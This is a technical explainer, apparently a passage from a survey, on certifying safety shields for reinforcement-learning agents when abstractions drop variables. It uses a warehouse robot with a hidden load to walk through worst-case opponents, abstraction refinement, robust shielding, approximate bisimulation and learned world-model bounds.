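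The two groups of encoders barely differed in accidents, despite the gap between 0 of 29 and 29 of 30. Of the 60 encoders, 59 kept the cart on the track in every test run. The exception was a plain encoder, which the count excludes. In the run where its cart reached the end of the track, the barrier still read 0.26. That run is one example of the failure the theory describes, but the other plain encoders controlled the cart safely without a usable bound.

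The estimates of γ and D also come from sampled runs, so the true values could be higher or lower. The method probably overstates the penalty for the plain encoders, because the researchers adjusted each barrier to the sampled states and then counted some of the same variation again. They present the estimates as a way to compare encoders during design, not as certificates, and they did not build a safety filter in any of the experiments.

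All the encoders received the physical state directly, and training used the true cart position, which a robot with only a camera might not have. The theory covers encoders that map each state smoothly to a latent, while many world models use memory or discrete codes. The theory also assumes that the lost variable is either completely hidden or recoverable in principle, but learned encoders will often let through a faint trace of it. Mootz and colleagues leave open how long a monitor would have to watch such a trace to give a reliable warning, and how much sensor noise it could tolerate.

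## How can a shield allow for a variable it cannot see?

A shield can give a hard guarantee without tracking a variable, as long as its designer knows how that variable could affect the next state. The simplest method is to assume the worst value at every step, which keeps the system safe but may block many harmless actions. Other methods add the variable back only where it changes whether the shield allows an action, or infer it from what has happened so far.

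### Treating the load as an opponent

The robot two cells from the ledge shows how the worst-case method works. Its shield tracks only distance and has a risk limit of 0.05. The shield underestimated the risk of driving on because the designer averaged over empty and loaded trips.

Instead of averaging, the designer can treat the load as a move by an imaginary opponent. The agent chooses an action, the opponent chooses any full state from the current fibre, and the next state follows from the probabilities for that full state. Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, build abstract models in this way. Each abstract state receives every next-state distribution that some member of its fibre has. For driving on from two cells away, there are two:

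- An empty robot ends up one cell from the ledge with probability 1.
- A loaded robot ends up one cell from the ledge with probability 0.8 and over it with probability 0.2.

The average risk for any mix of empty and loaded trips lies between these two cases, so the designer now has an interval from 0 to 0.2 instead of a single estimate. A change in the agent's policy can move the true average only within this interval. The shield uses the upper end, 0.2, which exceeds the limit of 0.05, so it blocks driving on in every trip. If 90% of the trips are empty, as in the original records, nine out of ten of these blocks are unnecessary.

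### Why the guarantee carries over

The abstract model can match every step of the full system, because the opponent can always choose the full state the system is in. The model may also do things the full system can't. This one-way match is called a simulation relation, and it makes the abstract model an over-approximation of the full system. Chadha and Viswanathan prove that if the abstract model satisfies a safety requirement, such as "the probability of a fall is at most 5%", then so does the full system.

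Their proof treats every choice as hostile, including the agent's. A similar argument works when the agent chooses its own actions. Suppose that no fibre mixes hazards with safe states. (If one does, the designer can count the whole fibre as a hazard.) Let u₀(z) be 1 if abstract state z is a hazard and 0 otherwise. Hazards keep the value 1 at every later step. For every other abstract state, calculate

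uₖ₊₁(z) = min over actions a of [ max over s in the fibre of z of Σ P(z′ | s, a) · uₖ(z′) ]

The sum runs over all abstract states z′, and P(z′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from the full state s into the fibre of z′.

Suppose the agent always takes the action that achieves the minimum. Then from any full state s in the fibre of z, the probability of reaching a hazard within k steps is at most uₖ(z). The proof is by induction on k. With no steps remaining, the two numbers are equal. Now assume the bound holds for k steps, and consider k + 1 steps from s. The agent's action a leads into the fibre of z′ with probability P(z′ | s, a), and the risk from there is at most uₖ(z′), so the total risk is at most Σ P(z′ | s, a) · uₖ(z′). The opponent maximises over a set of sums that includes this one, so the total risk is at most uₖ₊₁(z).

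Using the maximum removes bisimulation's requirement of equal transition probabilities, but it gives an upper limit on the risk instead of its exact value. The agent may still use the load to choose among the permitted actions, because each action's limit holds for every member of the fibre.

### An opponent that changes its mind

This opponent is stronger than a real load, because it can pick a different full state at every step. Suppose a route has a wet ramp, where an empty robot skids off with probability 0.1 because it has little grip, followed by a ledge, where a loaded robot slides off with probability 0.2. A real robot is either empty or loaded for the whole trip, so its risk is 0.1 or 0.2. The opponent can make the robot empty on the ramp and loaded at the ledge, for a risk of

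1 − 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.28

With a limit of 0.25, the shield would refuse a route that is acceptable for every real robot.

Holding the opponent to one load would solve this, but it can make the computation much harder. Starre and colleagues report that finding the best policy against an arbitrary set of possible models is strongly NP-hard. Polynomial-time methods exist if the opponent may choose again in each state, or for each state and action. So some of the unnecessary caution comes from keeping the computation manageable.

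### Splitting a fibre only where it matters

Counterexample-guided refinement starts with a coarse abstraction and restores a distinction only when a false alarm shows that it is needed. Researchers first developed it for systems without probabilities, and Chadha and Viswanathan extended it to MDPs. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Check the abstract model. If it meets the safety requirement, the full system does too, and the procedure stops.
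2. Otherwise, find a small part of the abstract model that is enough to break the requirement. This is the counterexample.
3. Test whether the full system can reproduce the counterexample, matching each abstract state only with members of its own fibre.
4. If it can, the full system is unsafe. If it can't, split a fibre where the test failed and start again.

In a system without probabilities, a counterexample to a simple safety rule is a path to a hazard. In an MDP, a path is not always enough. Suppose a robot circles a loop and has a small chance of falling on each lap. It eventually falls with probability 1, but any finite list of paths has a total probability below 1. Chadha and Viswanathan therefore use a small MDP as the counterexample. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard, but an algorithm can quickly find one with no unnecessary transitions by deleting transitions one at a time and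 keeping each deletion that still leaves the requirement broken.

Suppose an empty robot starts two cells from the ledge, and the designer wants to check a policy that drives on once and then stops. In the distance-only model, the opponent can choose the loaded robot, so the policy has a risk of 0.2 and exceeds the 0.05 limit. The counterexample is a single transition from "two cells away" to "over the ledge" with probability 0.2.

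To test the counterexample, the procedure lists both members of the fibre "two cells away" as candidates and removes any that can't reproduce the transition. The empty robot never goes over the ledge, so the procedure removes it, leaving only the loaded one. But the run starts with an empty robot, so the counterexample is false. The procedure then splits "two cells away" into an empty and a loaded state. In the new model, driving on has a risk of 0 from the empty state and 0.2 from the loaded state. The policy passes, and a shield computed from this model lets the empty robot drive on and stops the loaded one.

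If the run had started with a loaded robot, the counterexample would have been real, and no amount of splitting would have made the policy safe.

The shield now distinguishes loads at only one distance. With 20 distances, it has 21 abstract states instead of the 40 needed to track load at every distance. It can stop a loaded robot two cells from the ledge, so it doesn't need to distinguish loads before then. Checking a fixed policy can take more splits. If the trip starts three cells away and the abstract state there still includes both loads, the opponent can turn an empty robot into a loaded one on the way, which produces another false counterexample and requires another split. Chadha and Viswanathan note that even without probabilities, one round of refinement may not eliminate the counterexample.

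Counterexample-guided refinement stops as soon as it has determined whether the requirement holds, whereas Dean and Givan's algorithm keeps splitting until it reaches a bisimulation. With a limit of 0.25, the distance-only model would have passed the first check without adding load.

### Separating the agent's choices from the opponent's

Treating every choice as hostile works for checking a policy, but a designer computing a shield wants to know how safe the agent can be if it chooses well. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) warns that merging the agent's choices with those the abstraction adds gives very loose results. Storm, a program for analysing probabilistic models, therefore keeps them separate by treating the abstract model as a game.

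Suppose the robot can also take a detour that has a risk of 0.03 whatever its load. Merging all the choices shows only that the risk lies between 0, when an empty robot drives on, and 0.2, when a loaded one does. In a game, the opponent picks the load and the agent responds. The agent takes the detour against the worst load, for a risk of 0.03, and drives on against the best load, for a risk of 0. The lowest achievable risk therefore lies between 0 and 0.03. Since even the upper bound is below 0.05, the designer knows that a safe action exists for every load without splitting anything.

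If the two limits are too far apart to settle the question, Storm splits some of the fibres and solves the game again. *MeGARA* (2014), which applies the idea to a class of models with random waiting times, explains that the limits can differ only if the choices behind them differ in at least one abstract state. In the robot example, this happens two cells from the ledge, where the opponent chooses an empty robot for the lower limit and a loaded one for the upper limit, so this is the fibre to split. *Temporal Logic Control for Stochastic Linear Systems using Abstraction Refinement* (2014) similarly splits only the regions where the game's solution leaves the outcome undecided.

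### Inferring the load from the past

Splitting a fibre helps a running shield only if the shield can tell which part the system is in. A robot without a weight sensor may still be able to infer its load from what it has done. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) build shields that keep a list of all the states the system could be in. After each action, the shield works out every state the action could have led to from those on the list, then removes any that don't fit the new observation. It allows an action only if, whichever list results, the agent can still be certain of avoiding all hazards.

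In the warehouse, a robot that has just left the unloading station must be empty, so the shield can let it drive on near the ledge. If the shield has just started and has no record of the last stop, "empty" and "loaded" are both on the list, so the shield must block the move. The model must also include every way the load can change. If staff sometimes add a parcel along the route and the model leaves this out, the shield will treat a loaded robot as empty.

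The robot could also test its brakes far from the ledge. Suppose a loaded robot slides in 20% of tests, as it does at the ledge, and an empty one never slides. A slide would prove that the robot is loaded, but even a hundred tests without a slide wouldn't remove "loaded" from the list of possibilities.

A shield that tolerates some risk can use the clean tests. Suppose it requires n of them before it lets the robot drive on. A loaded robot falls only if it passes all n tests and then slides at the ledge. If slides are independent, the probability is

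0.8ⁿ · 0.2

This is about 0.052 for six tests and 0.042 for seven, so seven tests keep the risk of the whole trip below 0.05, whatever share of the robots is loaded. The limit applies from the start of the trip, but a loaded robot that has passed all seven tests still has a risk of 0.2 on its next move. The calculation fails if the floor is dry at the test site and wet at the ledge.

Carr and colleagues' shields allow no chance of the hazard happening, so they need only a list of possible transitions, not their probabilities. For a shield that only avoids hazards, this list may contain transitions that never happen but must not omit any that do. Such a shield can end up blocking every action, so Carr and colleagues use shields that also keep the agent out of dead ends, from which it could not be sure of reaching its goal. These shields need an exact list, because a transition that doesn't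 exist could make a dead end seem to lead to the goal.

They tested the method in six grid worlds. In one, a rover receives only noisy readings of its position and battery level and must not run out of charge. In another, an agent that sees only nearby squares must evade a faster robot, and can scan the whole grid instead of moving. When the shield blocked moves that might end in a collision, the agent could scan to narrow down where the robot might be. The table gives the number of violations across 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six worlds, with at most one violation per episode.

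| Use of the shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

An agent given the list of possible states but no shield did not stay safe, because the list summarises the past and contains no predictions. An agent that had always trained with a shield had not learned to avoid the blocked actions itself, so it committed many violations when the shield was suddenly switched off.

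The method can require a lot of computation when a hidden variable has many possible values. Two possible loads give three possible lists at each distance, but ten give 1,023. Computing a suitable policy takes exponential time in the worst case, although all the shields in these experiments took no more than a few minutes. Tracking the past can make up for a missing sensor only if the designer knows that load exists and what it does, and includes it in the model.

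### Shields for sets of probabilities

*Robust Shielding* (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, June 2026) combines a worst-case opponent with a nonzero limit on risk. Its model gives each state-action pair a set of possible next-state distributions, and the opponent picks one at each step. The shield stores a budget y, the probability of a violation that the agent is still allowed, which starts at the overall limit p.

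The agent proposes a probability ρ(a) for each action and assigns a budget v(s′) to every state that might follow. The shield accepts the proposal if

Σ ρ(a) · [ max Σ μ(s′) · v(s′) ] ≤ y

The outer sum runs over actions, the maximum over the distributions μ in the set for that action, and the inner sum over next states. The agent may assign a different budget after each action. Every v(s′) must be at least β(s′), an upper limit on the risk the agent would face from s′ if it acted as safely as possible against the opponent.

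Suppose the robot two cells from the ledge has a budget of 0.05, and its risk of falling if it drives on is between 0 and 0.2. A fall uses a budget of 1, and the robot is safe if it stops one cell away. Driving on for certain would use 0.2 · 1 = 0.2, so the shield refuses it. But it accepts a proposal to drive on with probability 0.25 and brake otherwise, which uses 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.05, the whole budget. If the robot brakes, it can't try again later, so its risk for the whole trip is at most 5%. A shield that tested each attempt separately could let the risk build up.

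Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove two main results for a model with known sets:

- **Soundness.** If β at the starting state is at most p, every policy that follows the shield violates the safety rule with probability at most p, whatever the opponent does. The shield also never runs out of acceptable proposals.
- **Approximate optimality.** For every safe policy, some policy that the shield accepts earns almost as much reward. If total reward always lies between −B and B, the loss is at most 2Bε, where ε = d / (d + p − β₀). Here β₀ is the value of β at the start, and d is the largest error in β. With p = 0.05, β₀ = 0.01 and d = 0.001, the loss is at most about 5% of B. If β is exact, nothing is lost.

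The optimality result requires β₀ to be strictly below p. It also requires the history of abstract states and actions to determine the full history. The robot at the ledge doesn't meet this second condition, because an empty and a loaded robot can pass through the same distances.

The two robots also fail the bisimulation condition that both results share. This condition requires all members of a fibre to have the same set of possible probabilities of moving to each abstract state. When the probabilities are known exactly, the empty robot's set contains only a risk of 0, and the loaded robot's contains only 0.2. The method allows for uncertainty about probabilities, but it doesn't by itself allow for a dropped variable that changes them.

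The designer can add this in a further step, by giving every member of a fibre the union of all the members' sets. Both robots then have a set that contains 0 and 0.2, so the condition holds. This enlarged model covers the real warehouse, because the opponent could choose the true probability at every step. The soundness result therefore applies to the warehouse, but the optimality result still doesn't, because the distances don't reveal the load. A shield that could see the load would let every empty robot drive on without restriction.

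### Why more data may not help

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also learn the sets from samples. For each transition, they calculate a confidence interval from the number of times it occurred. If the true probabilities lie within all the intervals, the shield is safe in the real system, so the guarantee has the same confidence as the intervals. A transition that never occurred is a problem, because its probability might just be low. If nobody fell in 100 trips, a 95% interval still reaches up to

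1 − 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 0.036

To rule out a transition altogether, the designer has to know which ones are possible or assume a minimum probability for those that are.

The researchers tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. With few or moderate numbers of samples, shields that used a single best estimate often broke the safety limit, although they often earned high rewards. The robust shields met the limit, but with too few samples the researchers sometimes couldn't build one, because the sets were so wide that no policy could guarantee the limit. With more samples, reward approached that of a shield with the true probabilities. Each safety figure comes from 15 test episodes in each of three training runs, which is too few to detect a small excess over the limit.

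For the robot, a confidence interval can give false reassurance. If 20 of 1,000 recorded trips ended in a fall, the 95% interval for the pooled risk is about 1.2% to 3.1%. With 200 falls in 10,000 trips, it narrows to about 1.7% to 2.3%. Neither interval includes the loaded robot's risk of 20%, because both measure uncertainty about the average, which is wrong for every robot. The range from 0 to 0.2 has a different cause, so the designer can narrow it only by splitting the fibre, not by recording more trips.

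Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, use probability intervals to decide when to collect more data. They calculate the best achievable probability of success under the worst and the best values in the intervals:

- If the worst case meets the requirement, they use the resulting controller.
- If even the best case doesn't, they stop, because more samples are unlikely to help.
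- Otherwise, they collect more samples and try again.

This works because, for any given action, all the states in a region have the same probabilities of moving to each region next. Their method ensures this by dividing a continuous state space into regions and defining each action by a target point. A low-level controller reads the exact state and calculates the command that would bring the system to the target if there were no noise. An action is available in a region only if the controller can do this from every state in it.

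A warehouse designer could do something similar with a brake controller that presses harder when the robot is loaded, so that load doesn't change where the robot stops. The shield could then ignore load, but the brake controller would have to measure it, and the brakes would need enough force for the heaviest parcel. If nobody can measure the load exactly, *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) offers a related approach for parameters known only imprecisely. It includes both this uncertainty and the effect of random noise in the probability intervals, and the guarantee for its controllers holds with a confidence level that the user sets.

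### Choosing different variables

A designer can sometimes make a coarse abstraction work by changing what it measures. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) studies shields that divide a continuous state space into a grid. The grid cells are the fibres, and the opponent may move to any cell reachable from at least one state in the current cell.

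One of their examples is a point that circles an obstacle and never touches it. On a coarse square grid, the opponent can shift the point slightly inwards at every step until it hits the obstacle, so the computation marks every cell as unsafe. The point's radius stays constant as it circles, so on a grid of angle and radius the opponent can't move it inwards from one ring of cells to the next. The table shows the savings in three simulated systems.

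| System | Original variables | New variables | Cells before | Cells after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | horizontal and vertical position | angle and radius | 176,400 | 27,300 |
| Bouncing ball | height and velocity | energy and velocity | 520,000 | 650 |
| Pole on a cart | angle and angular velocity | angle and a shifted angular velocity | 900 | 400 |

For the ball, the computation time fell from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. When Brorholt and colleagues tried energy and height as the variables instead, the shield marked every cell as unsafe. They determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling, so each cell mixed two very different situations.

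The shield for the pole drops the cart's position and velocity. In this task, the hazard is the pole tipping too far, and driving the cart too far from its starting point only incurs a penalty. The cart's position also doesn't affect the pole's motion, so it is a true reward variable here. When the hazard was the cart leaving its track, dropping position made a certificate impossible.

Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield computed with the new variables is safe in the original system, even if several original states share the same new values. The proof holds only if the computation finds every cell that could come next. Their software estimates these cells by sampling, which could miss one. An earlier method with guaranteed results took 41 hours for the ball on the original grid.

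For the warehouse robot, a useful new variable might be the distance that would remain between it and the ledge after an emergency stop. A robot that is 2 metres from the ledge and needs 1.3 metres to stop has a margin of 0.7 metres. A lighter robot that needs 1 metre to stop has the same margin at 1.7 metres from the ledge. The margin stays constant during steady braking, as the ball's energy does during free fall. The shield could use this one number in place of distance, speed and load, but the robot would still have to measure or estimate all three to calculate it.

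### When no shield exists

If the worst-case computation finds no permitted action, either the abstraction is too coarse or the task cannot be made safe. Suppose the robot is two cells from the ledge and standing in a truck lane. Braking leaves it in the lane, with a collision risk of 0.1 whatever its load. Driving on has a risk of 0 if the robot is empty and 0.2 if it is loaded. In the worst case, where the robot is loaded, braking is the safest action, but its risk exceeds the 0.05 limit. In the best case, where the robot is empty, it can drive on with no risk. The outcome is therefore undecided, and it makes sense to split the fibre.

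After the split, the shield lets an empty robot drive on. For a loaded robot, the lowest risk is still 0.1, and this is now the true value, so the shield must keep loaded robots from entering the lane. If a loaded robot can start there, no shield can guarantee the limit, and the designer has to change the system or the requirement, for example by lowering speeds, fitting stronger brakes, stopping the trucks while a robot crosses, or accepting a 10% risk. Falling back on the least risky action, as Pranger and Könighofer's library does, may be the best choice at that moment, but the risk still exceeds the limit.

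In a larger system, the reason for the failure may be hard to find. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, search for a short sequence of events that makes a violation unavoidable. In their example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the system chooses a whole number y, subject to two rules:

- If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1.
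- If x is 2 or more, the current y must be below x.

The environment can choose 1 and then 2. At the second step, y must be above 1 and below 2, which is impossible. In a warehouse, one rule might require the robot to leave a lane one step after a truck signals, and another might forbid it from moving while a person is in front of it. If a truck signals and a person then steps in front of the robot, it can't obey both rules.

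To find such a sequence, the method writes out k steps of the rules as one logical formula and uses a solver to look for events that lead to a violation whatever the system does. Sometimes no fixed sequence works, but the environment can still force a violation by reacting to the system's moves, so Rodríguez and colleagues also search for strategies that depend on earlier moves. Any strategy they find proves that no shield exists for those rules. A failed search doesn't prove that a shield exists, because there may be a longer strategy.

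## How are approximate and learned abstractions certified?

States that share a fibre often differ only slightly, like two robots carrying parcels of almost the same weight. An exact bisimulation would still separate them. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) points out that even an infinitesimal change in one transition probability can stop two states from being bisimilar. Approximate methods accept a small error and limit its effect on safety. If the abstraction is learned, the designer also has to estimate the error from data.

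### A small error at every step

Spork and colleagues define approximate bisimulation for Markov chains, so the designer first fixes the agent's policy, which turns an MDP into a chain. A relation R then pairs similar states. Every state is its own partner, and if s is a partner of t, then t is a partner of s. R is an ε-bisimulation if any two partners s and t satisfy two conditions:

- they have the same labels, such as "safe" or "hazard";
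- P(s, A) ≤ P(t, R(A)) + ε for every set of states A.

P(s, A) is the probability of moving from s into A, and R(A) contains every state paired with a state in A. The transitions of t therefore match the transitions of s, except for a probability of at most ε. When ε is 0, this is ordinary bisimulation.

For an abstraction, the second condition becomes simpler. If two states are in the same fibre, their probabilities of moving into any given set of fibres may differ by at most ε.

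Spork and colleagues also give a bound that Bian and Abate proved. Consider any property that depends only on the labels seen during n steps, such as "the robot falls within n steps". Its probabilities from two partners differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

This follows from running the system from both states side by side. At each step, one can match the possible next states so that the two runs are in partner states again with probability at least 1 − ε. The runs therefore stay in partner states for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, and their labels agree as long as they do. The table gives the bound for ε = 0.001.

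| Steps | Largest possible difference in probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 |
| 10,000 | more than 0.999 |

The bound can't be improved in general. Suppose a robot patrols beside a ledge. It never falls when empty, and falls with probability 0.001 at each step when loaded. An abstraction that ignores the load meets the definition with ε = 0.001. Over 1,000 steps, the loaded robot's probability of falling grows to 0.63, while the empty robot's stays at zero.

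A small error per step therefore isn't enough to certify a long deployment. To keep the difference below 0.01 over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.00001. Even if a loaded robot never fell in testing, the designer would need about 300,000 test steps to show with 95% confidence that its risk of falling per step is that low.

Spork and colleagues give another bound for tasks with a definite end. Let N be the number of steps until the system reaches either a hazard or a state from which no hazard is possible. The probabilities of ever reaching a hazard differ by at most ε times the expected value of N. If ε is 0.001 and a trip lasts 20 steps on average and ends in a closed bay, the difference is at most 0.001 · 20 = 0.02 per trip. The difference can again add up over many trips.

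This second bound requires a separate label for states from which no hazard is possible. For example, the patrolling robot never falls when empty, but when loaded it eventually falls with probability 1, however small ε is. The extra label would prevent the empty and loaded states from being partners.

Small differences can also add up within a fibre. Suppose each extra kilogram raises the probability of sliding by 0.01. Robots whose loads differ by one kilogram are partners with ε = 0.01, but the probability of sliding differs by 0.2 between an empty robot and one carrying 20 kilograms. A designer who kept merging partners would put all these robots in one fibre. The designer has to split the loads into separate fibres somewhere, and there may be no single best place to do it. Spork and colleagues prove that deciding whether any valid grouping merges two given states is NP-complete.

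### An error measured as a distance

For machines with continuous motion, engineers can bound how far a simplified model's outputs are from the real system's. If the outputs never differ by more than δ, engineers enlarge the unsafe region by δ and check that the simplified model stays out of it. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems*, credit this kind of approximate bisimulation to Girard and Pappas.

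For example, if a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall and δ is 0.1 metres, the robot in the small model must stay at least 0.6 metres away to guarantee that the real robot meets the requirement. If the modelled robot comes within 0.4 metres, the real robot gets too close. If its closest distance is between 0.4 and 0.6 metres, the small model can't establish whether the real robot meets the requirement.

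Here δ limits the total error at every moment, so the designer doesn't have to multiply it by the number of steps. But if a dropped variable grows without limit and affects the output, no finite δ is large enough, just as the fibre defect was infinite for an unstable hidden variable.

Tran and colleagues calculate δ for systems with known linear equations. They rewrite the state as new variables, each a combination of the original ones, and rank these by how strongly the inputs can move them and how strongly they affect the outputs. They then drop the lowest-ranked variables. The resulting error comes partly from the starting state and partly from the inputs. Standard methods for shrinking models usually assume that the system starts at zero, so they omit the error from the starting state and can't by themselves support a safety proof. In experiments, Tran and colleagues reduced systems with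 around a thousand variables to tens of variables, with errors small enough to settle the safety questions.

For systems with noise, the two kinds of error can occur together. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) includes guarantees that two trajectories stay within a given distance with a given probability. Such a guarantee applies to many safety requirements, but it takes more computation and can be more conservative than one tailored to a single requirement.

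### Reusing a certificate from a simpler model

A designer may have a certificate for a simple model of a drone but not for the drone itself. The model could be a point that accelerates in any direction, whereas a real drone has to tilt before it can move sideways. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues, 2026) adapts the simple model's barrier function instead of computing a new one.

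Let b₁ be the barrier for the simple model. For each state x of the real drone, let x̂ be the closest state of the simple model, and let V measure the mismatch between them. The new barrier is

b₂(x) = b₁(x̂) − φ(V)

The function φ is a safety margin that grows with the mismatch. Choosing it is easiest when all the rates are proportional. Suppose V shrinks at a rate of at least c₁ · V, the barrier may fall at a rate of at most c₂ · b₁, and the remaining error in the dynamics is at most c₃ · V. Then φ(V) = k · V is a valid margin if

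k · (c₁ − c₂) ≥ c₃

With c₁ = 3, c₂ = 1 and c₃ = 0.4, k can be 0.2, so a mismatch of 0.5 lowers the barrier by 0.1. If c₁ is smaller than c₂, the mismatch disappears too slowly and no margin of this form works.

Bousias and colleagues simulated a four-rotor drone flying between spherical obstacles. Its planned path would have hit the obstacles, but the filter kept it clear of them. This is weak evidence for the margin because the matching state of the simple model copied the drone's own position and velocity, so V, and therefore the margin, was always zero.

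The proof also has a gap. A barrier for the simple model ensures that some acceleration keeps that model safe, but the proof assumes that every acceleration does. A drone that hasn't yet tilted may be unable to produce the acceleration it needs. The guarantee therefore holds only while the filter can find an acceptable command. Bousias and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable V can be hard to derive for complex systems, and suggest learning it from data.

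### Estimating the error of a learned model

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, learn an abstraction without a prior model of the environment and then estimate its error. They record a trained policy in operation and use the recordings to train an encoder with a finite number of latents, a model of the transitions between latents, and a simplified policy that reads only the latent. A standard verification program can then calculate the simplified policy's risk in the latent model.

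The difference from the real risk depends on the transition loss L. At each step, the real environment and the latent model each assign probabilities to the next latent. L is the average total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of latents. It plays the role of ε, but as an average instead of a maximum. Delgrange and colleagues prove that

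average of |real risk − latent risk| ≤ γ · L / (1 − γ)

This formula discounts risk by a factor γ between 0 and 1 at each step, so a hazard t steps away counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one. At γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.001 allows a gap of 0.099, about the same as the ε-bisimulation bound for 100 steps. A hazard 500 steps away has a weight below 0.007, so the bound hardly limits the error in its probability.

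To estimate L, Delgrange and colleagues run the simplified policy in the real environment. At each step they take one minus the probability that the model gave to the latent that actually came next, and they average the results. The average is within e of its true value, with confidence at least 1 − δ, after

ln(4/δ) / (2e²) steps.

About 22,000 steps are enough for e = 0.01 with 95% confidence. But at γ = 0.99, the bound on the risk gap multiplies any error in the loss by 99. To know that bound to within about 0.01, the designer needs e = 0.0001, which takes about 219 million steps.

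Randomness causes a bigger problem, because the average measures an upper limit on L, not L itself. Take the loaded robot that slides over the ledge with probability 0.2. A perfect model has L = 0 for this move. But it gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.8 in 80% of cases and 0.2 in the rest, so the average is

0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.32

If every step were like this, the upper bound on the risk gap would be about 32, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The certificate is therefore useful mainly when the next latent is almost predictable.

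### Why a new policy can void the certificate

Delgrange and colleagues bound the average gap over the simplified policy's stationary distribution in the real environment, which is the share of time the policy spends in each state in the long run. The bound does not limit the gap in each individual state. They assume that the stationary distribution doesn't depend on the starting state and that no latent state contains both hazardous and safe states.

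Their limit for individual states is much weaker. If the policy spends shares w₁ and w₂ of its time in two states with the same latent, the risks of these states differ by at most

[γ · L / (1 − γ)] · (1/w₁ + 1/w₂)

With L = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, the average gap is below 0.01. But if the shares are 10% and 0.1%, the limit on the difference between the two states is about 10, again too large to rule anything out, so a rare state can still be much more dangerous than the common state that shares its latent.

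As with the shield that averaged over loads, a new policy can make the rare state common. Suppose the encoder ignores load, and only 1% of the robots that drive on two cells from the ledge are loaded. The latent model learns a slide probability of 0.01 · 0.2 = 0.002. Its error is 0.002 for empty robots and 0.198 for loaded ones, so the loss for this move is

0.99 · 0.002 + 0.01 · 0.198 ≈ 0.004

If the agent then learns to carry a parcel on every trip, the loss rises to 0.198, about 50 times its earlier value, although neither the encoder nor the warehouse has changed. The designer has to estimate the loss again under the new policy. Conformal calibration has the same weakness.

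Limiting how much the policy changes in each update may help. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) keep each new policy close to the current one while training a world model, and prove that this leads to steady improvement. Their algorithm matched or exceeded strong alternatives on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. However, SPI stands for "safe policy improvement", which concerns reward rather than hazards. Many small updates can also add up to a very different policy, so an old estimate of the loss would still become outdated.

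### Simulating futures in a world model

A shield can also sample possible futures from a world model instead of using a finite model. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did this with DreamerV3, a world model that learns from images. Their shield needs no hand-made model of the safety dynamics, only labels that mark unsafe states.

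Before each action, the shield simulates 512 futures of 15 steps each, in which the agent takes the proposed action and then follows its current policy. A separate network, called a safety critic, estimates the danger beyond that point, which extends the horizon to 30 steps. The shield accepts the action if at least 99% of the futures are safe, meaning at most five are unsafe. Otherwise, a backup policy trained to avoid violations chooses the action.

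The 99% comes from a target of 90% safety plus an allowance of 0.09 for error. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the estimated risk is within e of the true risk, with confidence at least 1 − δ, if

- the total variation error of the model's one-step predictions is at most e/n in every state, where n is the horizon;
- the number of samples is at least (2/e²) · ln(2/δ).

With e = 0.09 and n = 30, the model's error may be at most 0.003 in every state. By the second formula, 512 samples give only about 75% confidence for each check. More samples would raise the confidence but wouldn't correct an error in the model.

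In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) extend the result to continuous states and actions. They assume that the model's error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (another measure of how much two distributions differ), is at most e²/(2n²) in every state. They call this assumption quite strong and write that it may hold only after the agent has sufficiently explored the whole state space. They suggest that accuracy in the safety-relevant states might be enough, but then the designer has to know which states those are. When the shield intervenes, safety also depends on the backup policy having finished learning.

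When the agent can't observe the full state, the theory also assumes that the latent retains all the information about that state in the agent's history. A planner's latent can violate this assumption even when a hazard is clearly visible, as happened with the block in the maze.

The experiments show fewer violations but do not establish a guarantee against them. In the five Atari games tested in 2023, the shielded agent committed fewer violations during training than the same agent without a shield. Violations fell from 427,476 to 10,936 in *Kung-Fu Master*, but only from 167,933 to 132,147 in the racing game *Enduro*. These figures come from a single training run per game. In the 2024 tests on simulated robots, three versions of the method cut violations by roughly half or slightly more compared with a penalty-based algorithm, but the agents learned more slowly.

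### Covering every state behind a latent

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, replace the average over a fibre with a worst case. If h is the encoder and f gives the system's next state, the possible successors of a latent z are

g(z) = { h(f(x)) : h(x) = z }

The set contains one successor for every full state that the encoder maps to z. This is the imaginary opponent from worst-case shields, applied to a learned encoder. The method has four steps:

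1. Train an encoder whose structure ensures that each fibre is a single connected region.
2. Find the latents that could be unsafe by encoding random points from each unsafe region, drawing a convex shape around the results and enlarging it. For the goal, keep only latents that no state outside the goal can share.
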